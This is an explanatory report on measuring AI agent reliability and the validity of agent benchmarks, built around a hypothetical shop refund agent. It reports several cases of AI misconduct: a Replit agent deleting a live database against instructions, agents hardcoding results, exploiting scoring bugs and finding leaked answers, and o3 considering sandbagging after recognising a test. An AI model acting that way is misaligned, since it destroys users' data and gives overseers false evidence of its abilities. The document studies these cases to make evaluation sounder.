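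**Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The main metric is based on the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. If the agent gives task i a confidence of cᵢ between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then:

P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose three agents each handle four requests, and each succeeds three times and fails once:

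| Agent | Confidence in its three successes | Confidence in its failure | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.79 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 0.81 |
| C | 95% | 30% | 0.98 |

Agent A is overconfident. Agent B is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its success rate, but the shop can't use that confidence to tell which requests went wrong. Agent C also has good discrimination, meaning its confidence is lower on the requests it gets wrong, so the shop could have staff check its low-confidence cases. Rabanser and colleagues also measure calibration and discrimination separately, because an agent can improve at one but not the other.

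**Safety** combines the frequency of violations with their severity:

S = 1 − (share of trials with a violation) × (average severity of those trials)

The worst violation in each trial counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If an agent misstates the delivery time slightly in 8 of 200 trials, S is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.99. An agent that pays thieves in 2 of 200 trials also scores 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1), although no shop would consider the two agents equally safe.

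The severity scale also seems lenient in places. Rabanser and colleagues have a language model rate each error from 0 to 10, with instructions that suggest 6 to 8 for exposed personal data. Ratings in that range then count as only 0.5.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does catastrophic harm 1% of the time. The safety score can also hide the agent's serious violations, though to a lesser extent, so the shop should list each one separately.

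### Testing 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others because of errors in the benchmark. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, so real services that leave it on may be less consistent.

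For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. Other tests changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", or made tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order.

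Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible reason is the formula for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds only 10% of the time must score at least 0.64, because it fails most tasks every time, while an agent that succeeds half the time can score 0. A model can therefore lose consistency as it becomes much more useful, which may partly explain the slow progress in overall reliability.

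Rewording affected some models much more than others. On τ-bench most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several lost a lot. The team attributes this to an airline agent having only a few valid actions, whereas an agent on the open web may misread one phrase and pursue a completely different search. The refund agent is more like the airline agent, which is mildly reassuring. Some of the failures might also have come from details GPT-4o lost in its rewrites, because the automatic clean-up removed stray formatting and very short rewrites but did not check for missing details.

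The agents coped well with technical faults, and most scores were close to 1. But fewer faults reached them than the test's 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a conversation with ten calls, the agent would encounter a fault about one time in five. Even an agent that gave up at every fault that reached it would keep about 81% of its accuracy.

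The shop can run a stricter test by making the payment tool fail in every trial, as in the 60 timeout tasks. This gives many more chances to see how the agent responds, though it doesn't estimate how often faults occur in real use.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On τ-bench, though, every agent was still overconfident, and most models' confidence ratings distinguished successes from failures no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could tell their successes from their failures to some extent, but newer models were not clearly better at this than older ones.

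A further problem for the refund agent is that a confidence rating given after the task comes too late to stop a payment. The shop would have to ask for the rating just before the payment and test whether ratings given at that point separate good refunds from bad ones.

Recent models also committed far fewer violations on τ-bench. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. Most violations were of low or moderate severity.

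These results come from one harness per benchmark, and other harnesses could give very different reliability profiles. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The violation counts depend on GPT-4o's judgments, and Im's experiments suggest that a model judge can miss most forbidden changes when the conversation goes smoothly. If newer models break rules in subtler ways, some of the apparent improvement may only mean that their transcripts look better to the judge.

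Rabanser and colleagues also argue that testers could have used their metrics to spot the risk of several well-known failures in advance. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They suggest that testers could have rephrased the instruction to see whether the agent still obeyed, and rated the severity of its errors. This is plausible, but they linked their metrics to the incident afterwards and did not test the Replit agent.

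### Would a more capable agent make these measures unnecessary?

One objection is that reliability is just a by-product of capability. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and is right to be fully confident. If developers keep making agents more capable, they may not need to measure reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify and work around, while the other fails on different tasks on each run.

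For outcome consistency, the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At an average success rate of 50%, C can be anywhere from 0 to 1, but it can't fall below 0.64 at 90% or below 0.96 at 99%. The shop will therefore learn more from measuring consistency on disputes than on routine refunds.

The same argument doesn't work for robustness or safety. An agent with 99% accuracy on clean tests could still mishandle half of the orders that arrive in two parcels, if the tests included no such orders. The 1% of cases it fails could also include one where it leaks a customer list.

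A second objection is that some of these qualities are not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that consistently produced the same ideas would not be much use. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise users to drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. The shop needs consistent refunds, but it doesn't need the agent to look up the order and the policy in the same sequence each time.

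### Success rates inside one company

The kind of work can matter more than any change in wording or data format. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how well coding agents do the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

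The differences between functions were larger. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. These figures cover a different period from the 46%, so they are not a breakdown of it. Still, a manager who knew only the 46% would probably assign agents too little monitoring and too much serving code.

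OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which can change an average just as the shop's mix of cases does. With rates of 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for serving tasks, a team that went from equal numbers of each to 80% monitoring would see its average rise from 52% to 68% with the same agents. This is still a gain for the team, because it is using its agents more sensibly.

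The success rates also depend on how OpenAI judges success. In its September report, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judged the tasks and that the results excluded cases with uncertain outcomes, which may well be harder than average. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before that report had needed at least one human intervention. The November report used an updated method and counted only successes without intervention, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the September ones.

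Some weaknesses, such as poor research judgment, may not appear in any of these rates, because an agent can complete a requested experiment even if that experiment was a poor choice. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

The shop's 50% for disputes might average out a similar spread. For example, the agent may handle complaints about a wrong colour well and complaints about missing parcels badly. But if the shop divides its 100 dispute tasks into five kinds, each kind has only about 20 tasks and a margin of error of roughly 22 points. The shop would do better to read the failures first, guess which kinds of dispute the agent handles badly, and write new tasks for those.

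### Recovery from errors

Many errors do no lasting harm because the agent notices and corrects them. *When to Intervene?* (2026) measured how often agents recovered from their errors without outside help. In OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, they recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (55%). In web tasks they recovered from 66 of 201 (33%). Recovery typically took two steps. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, their recovery rates ranged from 44% to 64%.

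A supervisor who stopped the agent at its first error would therefore often interrupt a run that was about to recover. Waiting is reasonable when the agent opens the wrong menu, which it can close again, but not when it sends a $64 refund to the wrong card, because it may have no way to get the money back.

*LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistant tasks, has a formula for the quality of an agent's response to errors:

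recovery quality = (retries with changed inputs + switches to another tool) ÷ calls after an error

The formula gives no credit for repeating exactly the same call or for giving up. That is sensible when the agent has mistyped an order number, but less suitable for temporary faults, because repeating the call may well be right after a brief network failure.

When a payment request times out, the agent should look up the payment before it retries. If the request never reached the payment system, the agent should send it again. But if the money moved and only the confirmation was lost, a second request would pay the customer twice.

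In the shop's 60 timeout tasks, 56 customers received exactly one refund. Suppose the agent passed two of the other four cases to staff with an accurate explanation and paid the remaining two customers twice. The high robustness ratio of 0.98 would not reveal the double payments.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat recoverability as a separate part of reliability. They also argue that an agent has behaved reliably when it detects that it lacks good grounds for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. By this rule, the shop could count 58 successes if staff agree that the two handovers were justified. It should still report the number of handovers, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by passing every case to staff.

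Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, and a double payment could involve all of them. The lost confirmation is a failure of a technical component. Retrying without a check is a failure of the operational loop, in which the agent acts and reacts to results. Paying money that the shop doesn't owe is a failure of conduct, and having no one watch for duplicates is a failure of governance. The easiest repair may be at a different level from the first fault. For example, a payment system that rejects a second refund for the same item would prevent the loss even if the network stayed unreliable.

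The harness may account for some of the recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several software frameworks that handle failed calls automatically, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If a shop switched on such a plugin for its payment tool, the plugin could make a payment twice even though the model called the tool only once. Starace found that agents recovered from failed calls more often in one harness than in another, which is another reason to test recovery with the real settings.

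### Writing the statement of limitations

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. The claim "The agent handles refunds reliably" includes none of these. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet define failure or describe the operating conditions for AI agents in general, because people may disagree about what counts as failure and an agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction. They present their metrics as a first measurable step towards the formal guarantees that engineers give for aircraft, not as a replacement for them.

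Both positions seem right for different agents. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, but the shop has already written success criteria, a statement of use and an estimate of how often each kind of case occurs. It can therefore make specific claims. The statement might look like this, with invented results and with 95% confidence intervals for the main rates:

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
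| System | Refund agent, configuration 12, tested in June in a sandbox with simulated customers |
| Conditions of use | Website chat with US customers, in English or Spanish, about the shop's own products and refunds up to $100 |
| Definition of success | The right customer gets the right result once, and the agent takes no forbidden action |
| Routine refunds | 95 of 100 succeeded (89–98%) |
| Exchanges | 80 of 100 succeeded (71–87%) |
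| Disputes | 50 of 100 succeeded (40–60%) |
| Spanish | 172 of 200 routine refunds succeeded (81–90%) |
| Two parcels | 28 of 30 succeeded when the item was in the first parcel, and 2 of 30 when it was in the second |
| Payment timeouts | The agent paid 2 of 60 customers twice |
| Stolen accounts | The agent paid the thief in 10 of 40 attempts |
| Agent's own confidence | At least 90% in 41 of the 50 failed disputes, so staff should not use it to decide which disputes to check |
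| Not tested | Orders in three or more parcels, gift cards, languages other than English and Spanish, and exchanges that take longer than two weeks |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or refund policy |

The Spanish figure comes from the larger test the shop ran after the first 60 tasks gave an unclear result. The two-parcel entry gives separate figures for the first and second parcel because the average of 50% would be wrong for both. Staff or ordinary software can also see which parcel an item came in before any money moves. A limitation such as "may struggle with complex orders" would be much harder to act on because nobody could tell which orders it covered.

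Without the row for untested conditions, a manager might assume that the agent had passed tests involving gift cards. The shop can test these conditions over time, starting with those that are common or could be expensive.

Someone who didn't write the tests should try to use the statement before the shop relies on it. The shop could give two members of staff the same 20 new tickets and ask each of them which ones fall inside the tested conditions, which involve a known weakness and which are untested. If they sort the tickets differently, the wording needs more work.

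The last row follows Pan and colleagues' rule that evidence may no longer hold once the system changes. If the shop repairs the order tool so that it lists both parcels together, the two-parcel result no longer applies. The results for exchanges and disputes might not apply either, because the agent uses the same tool for those.

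## Checking whether the results can be believed

The confidence intervals in the shop's statement cover only the chance variation from which tasks and runs ended up in the test. They don't cover a wrong answer key, a broken tool in the sandbox, or an agent that found the answers somewhere. Any of these problems could change the 87.5% without widening the interval, and running more tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the figure.

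### Construct, content and predictive validity

Validity is how well a result supports the claim someone draws from it. The same 95% may support the claim that the agent follows the refund policy in ordinary cases, but not the claim that it can run customer service. Tabassi and colleagues recommend three concepts that psychologists and political scientists use to check their measures. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is meant to. Content validity is whether it covers the full scope of that quality, and predictive validity is whether its scores forecast what happens in real use.

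| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Sign that the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does a pass require the ability that the score is supposed to measure? | An agent that does nothing passes some of the tasks |
| Content | Do the tasks cover everything in the claim? | A kind of case in the statement of use has no tasks |
| Predictive | Do agents with higher scores do better with real customers? | A new version gains ten points in the sandbox, but staff correct just as many of its refunds in the pilot |

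*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives an example of poor content validity. An analysis compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 93% of the relevant coverage concerned whether models make up facts or perform reliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. A regulator could therefore learn nothing about those three abilities from a model's scores on these benchmarks.

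### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Two groups have reviewed the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them in 2025. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25, and learned of the earlier review only afterwards. The two lists have 20 tasks in common.

An agent could fail any of the 25 tasks even if it did its job properly. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had faults in the database, tools or grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

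Kirgis and colleagues then removed the 25 flawed tasks, which raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The flawed tasks were half of the set, so the average on them must have been about 1.6%. An airline that trusted the original figure would have thought the agents about half as dependable as they were on the sound tasks.

The 40% may still be too generous. The reviewers looked for trials that had failed unfairly, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed. This method misses tasks that agents pass unfairly, including some airline tasks. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. *Veritas* (2026), which examines how benchmarks grade agents, suggests a reason. In 24 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, often because the agent should refuse the request.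 A grader that checks only the database gives the same score to a well-explained refusal and to silence. The shop's own refusal tasks would have the same weakness unless the grader also checked what the agent told the customer.

Faulty tasks can distort other measures too. Rabanser and colleagues compared their results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 that Cuadron and colleagues had found sound. On the sound tasks, the agents' accuracy and calibration were generally much better, but their consistency and robustness were not reliably better. Calibration improved because faulty tasks can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and handles 90 of them correctly. If a faulty answer key fails 20 of those 90, the agent scores only 70%, well below its stated confidence.

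### Faulty graders and harnesses

A benchmark can grade agents incorrectly even when its tasks are sound. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 496 agent runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict in 92 of them (18.5%). The share was lowest on τ²-bench (9.8%) and highest on LiveMCPBench (30.5%), which uses a language model as its grader. Grading with code also produced errors. On BFCL, which checks function calls with code, 20% of the verdicts were wrong, in some cases because of punctuation or details irrelevant to the task.

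One τ²-bench customer cancelled two flights and asked what her other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the agent because it searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In the opposite error, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred her to staff without starting either return. The database stayed the same, nothing in the criteria required a return, and the agent passed.

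Across 112 runs, the τ²-bench grader failed eight good runs and passed three bad ones. Almost 10% of its verdicts were wrong, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the official score was only about 4.5 points too low. A score can therefore be roughly right while the list of failures, which a developer uses to decide what to fix, is misleading.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two runs picked at random would typically differ by about six points. For comparison, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points if the agent had an independent 69% chance of passing each of the 95 tasks. The variation comes partly from the agent and partly from the grader, which writes new criteria for every task on every run and then judges the agent by them.

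Two of the paper's four authors work for CoreThink AI, and the paper promotes its own benchmark, whose verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases. That benchmark used different tasks and models, so the comparison isn't fair. The paper also classifies the flight example as retail, which makes its breakdown by domain less trustworthy.

A fault in the evaluation harness can make a newer model's improvement look larger than it is. Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, tested a newer model on data analysis tasks, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is often sensible, but here it also let the model avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the lead disappeared.

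The story comes from Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a post based on Buleandra's talk at Arize's own conference. The agenda in Arize's *The AI Agent Evals Conference* lists the talk for June 4, 2026. Arize sells tools for inspecting transcripts, so it has a commercial interest in the story. The post doesn't explain what the defect was or how much of the gain was real. The story still shows why the shop should read some transcripts before switching models over a better score.

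### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Agents sometimes pass a task without doing the work it was meant to test. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. They used language models to search the logs for particular behaviours and checked a sample of the matches by hand. Most of their findings about behaviour come from 1,634 transcripts on three of the benchmarks.

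One of the three, AssistantBench, consists of questions that require web research. In eight cases, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in a public dataset or in a research paper. Eight cases hardly change an average over so many runs, but agents that search better might find the answers more often. On the two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

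A leak in the τ-bench harness did more damage. The official repository includes a ready-made agent whose prompt contains worked examples, some of which were tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. The shop could easily make the same mistake by pasting its best-handled tickets into the agent's instructions and later drawing test cases from the same tickets.

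The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported similar behaviour in a 2025 account of cheating in agent evaluations, which Kirgis and colleagues summarise. In one set of cybersecurity challenges, agents were supposed to break into a system to obtain a secret string of text, but some found the string in a blog post about the challenge. CAISI also saw agents exploit bugs in the scoring and return fixed answers in programming tasks. Other researchers found that agents on SWE-bench, a test of repairing bugs in real software, could read the official repair in the project's version history.

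Whether it matters that an agent found the answer instead of working it out seems to depend on whether the same shortcut will be available in use. A programmer may be delighted when an agent finds a published repair, but no web page lists the right refund for a customer who writes in next month. Some people argue that finding the answer is itself a useful skill, so the success should count. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so the way it succeeded matters as well.

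Reading the logs doesn't reveal every kind of leak. If the test tasks were in the model's training data, the model may reproduce memorized answers, and the transcript will look like ordinary good work. Testers call this contamination. Tabassi and colleagues recommend testing agents in settings that differ meaningfully from those in their training data. The shop's tickets are private, so contamination is unlikely unless the shop has let the developer train on them.

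Overfitting is a more likely problem for the shop. If its engineers adjust the prompt after each test until the agent handles the same 300 tickets well, the score will rise more than the agent improves. The shop can set 100 tickets aside, keep its engineers from reading them, and use them only for the final test.

When testers find shortcuts, Kirgis and colleagues advise counting them separately in passed and failed trials. If 12 of 200 trials contain a shortcut but ten of those 12 failed, only two passes are in doubt, and the score is at most one percentage point too high. A language model can do much of the searching. In the τ-bench review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 of the 50 tasks, including 24 of the 25 that people had found faulty. A reviewer who read only those 33 would have had about a third fewer tasks to read and missed one faulty task.

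### Agents that recognise a test

A model may notice signs that it is being tested and change its behavior. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing very well on physics questions, and so should answer some of them wrongly on purpose. Testers call this sandbagging. In another case, o3 considered doing badly but then answered honestly. The score alone could not have shown that it had considered this.

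The effect can also go the other way, if an agent takes more care in a test than it does at work. An agent can behave differently in a test without doing so strategically. For example, the agent that published an iPhone app may have invented a phone number because of the test instructions.

These cases show that models sometimes change their behaviour in tests, but not how often or by how much this changes scores, so testers can't derive a standard correction from them. Running more trials won't help, because every trial may contain the same clues that it is a test. The shop can check for an effect by running the same tasks in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User 3 and an order for exactly $100.00, and the other with realistic names and amounts. If the agent verifies identity more often in the first version, its sandbox results are probably too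 good. The supervised pilot is a further check because its customers are real.

### Scores that are too low

Suspicion of benchmarks usually focuses on inflated scores, but Kirgis and colleagues list four ways in which a score can understate an agent's ability and only three in which it can overstate it. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a cybersecurity benchmark, researchers improved a model's results by 10% just by installing some missing software packages. (The grading errors in CORE-Bench had a similar effect on Opus 4.5.)

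The harness and benchmark may also give conflicting instructions. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had found enough evidence. In the leaderboard's logs, about 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or an unavailable file. These obstacles may not have caused the failures, since agents also meet obstacles in tasks they complete.

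A low token limit can also make a test understate what an agent can do. In a study of cyberattack tasks that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents kept improving as their limit rose to 50 million tokens. A test that stops much earlier measures what the agent can do with few tokens, which may be what the shop wants to know, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

Underestimating an ability can be more dangerous than overestimating it when the ability is harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity evaluation because some refused the task or quietly stopped trying, and the grader counted both as failures. Without the transcripts, its researchers might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. An underestimate would do less harm to the shop, which might reject a good agent or pay staff to check cases that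 the agent handles well.

### Do good scores predict good results in use?

SWE-bench marks a repair as correct if the software passes its tests. In a 2026 METR study, also summarised by Kirgis and colleagues, maintainers of the software projects reviewed repairs that had passed and would have rejected nearly half of them. Many of their objections concerned the code's quality and readability or the project's own standards, which the tests don't measure.

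If an agent passes 70% of the tasks and maintainers would accept half of those repairs, its rate of usable repairs is 35%. The 70% is still accurate, because the repaired software does pass its tests. But a company that used this score to predict how much work its programmers could hand over to the agent would expect twice as much as it got. Maintainers also reject some repairs written by people, so the agent's rejection rate is most informative when compared with the rate for people.

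Customer service agents can differ in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. In 13 of the 25 sound airline tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues counted how often each model broke it. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An airline with many pushy customers would get much worse results from GPT-4 Turbo than the main score suggests. This is a prediction, because the customers in these tasks were simulated.

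The shop can test its own predictions in the supervised pilot. Suppose the sandbox tests predict a success rate of 87.5%, and the agent succeeds in 328 of 400 pilot conversations, or 82%. The gap is 5.5 points with a margin of about 5.1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the pilot happened to contain 260 routine refunds, 80 exchanges and 60 disputes, which is more disputes than usual. With that mix, the sandbox rates predict 85.3%:

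0.65 × 95 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.15 × 50 = 85.25

The remaining gap of about three points is within the margin. The sandbox may still be slightly too easy, but the pilot is too small to show it.

One pilot tests only one prediction, so to find out whether a higher sandbox score generally means better service, the shop would have to compare several versions of the agent in both settings. It could do this by recording both results each time it releases a new version. After five or six releases, it would know whether the versions that gained points in the sandbox also needed fewer corrections from staff.

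### Do graders agree with one another?

In August 2026, Caban argued that most agent evaluations lack basic evidence about their graders. If two competent graders often reach different verdicts on the same trial, the score depends on who did the grading. The share of verdicts on which they agree can be misleading, because two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time by luck. Statisticians therefore correct for chance. For two graders, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

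κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The model grader that passed all 200 of the shop's conversations, including the ten with violations, agreed with staff 95% of the time. Chance alone would also produce 95% agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Careful people can disagree about whether a task is fair, as the two reviews of the τ-bench airline tasks show. The reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. One flagged 50% of the tasks and the other 48%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 50%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.64. Caban proposes a minimum of about 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. The 0.64 is below both, though with only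 50 tasks it is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

Caban examined 55 papers, mostly on evaluating agents. Of these, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement, including the papers that introduced τ-bench, SWE-bench and GAIA. Only 11 used a suitable measure and explained the choice. Caban picked the papers to illustrate various problems, so these counts don't describe the whole field. Five of the papers also had nothing to grade.

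To check the coding, Caban had three language models classify the same papers. The four sets of answers agreed well on which measure, if any, a paper had reported (0.83 on a scale similar to kappa), but much less on whether the measure was suitable (0.54). The count of 26 is therefore fairly reliable, but Caban's broader claim that about 80% of the papers had some defect depends on who is judging.

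Graders written in code, such as those in τ-bench and SWE-bench, also need to be compared with people, at least on a sample. They give the same verdict every time, but they can be consistently wrong, as the expert review of BFCL found. Caban cites another study in which a grader that searched for matching text had a kappa of only 0.05 against people, while a single language model reached 0.57 and two people reached 0.84 with each other.

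Caban also argues that errors multiply across the stages of an evaluation. If the tasks keep 70% of the validity, the simulated customers 80% and the grader 75%, the result keeps at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). This argument is the weakest part of the paper. The first factor measures how far the tasks differ from an ideal set and the other two measure agreement, so it isn't clear what their product means. Errors can also cancel, as some did on τ²-bench. Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and found no usable value for the grading factor in any of the five benchmark set-ups examined.

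Caban accepts that agent evaluation has some worth, and claims only that it is less valid than practitioners currently acknowledge. That seems right, because the faults described here mostly shift scores by a few points, or at worst by about 20. A three-point lead on LiveMCPBench could reverse on the next run, but a 40-point lead almost certainly reflects a real difference on those tasks.

### A checklist

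These checks start with the ones that take little effort and could invalidate the whole result. A reader who can't run the agent can still ask the provider what each check found.

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the exact configuration of the agent and the conditions of use. "Configuration 12 settles routine refunds correctly in about 95% of cases" is specific enough to check.
2. Compare the claim with the list of tasks, and delete any part of the claim that no task covers.
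3. Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task, the grader needs another check for that task.
4. Run a known correct solution to every task. In *Veritas*, the official solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks because of problems with the set-up, and any agent would have failed there too.
5. Inspect the tasks that every agent fails, and those on which stronger agents do worse than weaker ones. These are the likeliest to have a wrong answer key.
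6. Search the agent's prompt, memory and files for test tasks, and search the web if the agent can use it. Then test the agent on some new tasks that nobody has used for tuning.
7. Read the failed transcripts and at least 30 random successes. If none of the 30 contains a shortcut, up to about 10% of all the successes still could.
8. Have two people and the automatic grader mark the same sample separately, and report kappa for each pair.
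9. Repeat the whole evaluation several times, including the grading, and report the spread.
10. Compare the predicted success rate for each kind of case with the results of a supervised pilot. If they differ by more than chance allows, believe the pilot and look for the fault in the test.

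## How evaluation evidence affects trust

Even if the shop's results pass all ten checks, they may change nothing. The manager may read only the 87.5%, and staff who know how badly the agent handles disputes may approve every payment it drafts because 200 tickets are waiting. The World Economic Forum's claim that evaluation builds trust depends on what people do with the results, so it needs evidence about people as well as agents.

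### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, trust is a person's attitude towards it, and reliance is something the person does. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. The staff member with 200 tickets may distrust the agent and rely on it anyway, and a manager who trusts it may still check every refund because the shop's bank insists.

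*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews how people work with automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Lee and See want people to rely on automation appropriately, which sometimes means relying on it less. People use a system where it fails if they trust it too much, and do work it would have done well if they trust it too little.

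Lee and See consider both how closely trust matches what a system can do and how precisely it distinguishes between the system's parts and between different times. This precision matters in the shop because a manager who expects the agent to be right 87.5% of the time has the right level of trust overall but doesn't know which cases to check. Staff who check 100 of 1,000 ordinary cases at random can expect to see 12 or 13 of the 125 failures, but they would see 50 if they checked the 100 disputes instead.

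*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) ties trust to a contract, which is something specific that a person expects an AI system to do. She trusts the system with that contract if she believes the system will keep it and accepts the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. Her trust is warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness, so one way to check is to ask whether she would trust the system less if it became less able to keep the contract.

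If the shop's manager trusts the agent because it writes courteous messages, her trust is unwarranted, even if the agent happens to be excellent today. She would trust it just as much if it began paying the wrong customers with equal courtesy. Her trust would be better founded if it came from staff checking 50 random refunds a week, because a serious decline would show up in the sample. By the same standard, a test from March can't warrant trust in an agent that the provider changed in May, because nothing that went wrong in May could have affected the March results. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on observed results extrinsic, whereas intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a system reasons in a way people consider sound.

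### From evidence to confidence

The World Economic Forum moves in a few sentences from measuring an agent to having "appropriate expectations and confidence" in it. Written out as an argument, this step needs four premises:

1. The evidence is valid.
2. It concerns this agent in this use.
3. The people who decide understand it.
4. They rely on the agent as far as the evidence supports, and no further.

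If all four premises are true, people will rely on the agent where it does well and handle the other cases themselves. The white paper doesn't state these premises explicitly, and any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

The first failed for the airline tasks in τ-bench. Half of them were flawed, and an airline that believed the published score would have trusted the agents too little. The second can fail even when the testing is done correctly. A provider may have correctly measured 96% on returns to a shoe shop whose customers all write in English, but a kitchenware shop with Spanish-speaking customers could not tell from that figure that the test did not cover cases like its own.

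The third premise often fails with small numbers. A manager may take "no violations in 200 runs" to mean that violations never happen. She may also assume that the agent's 95% for routine refunds applies to disputes.

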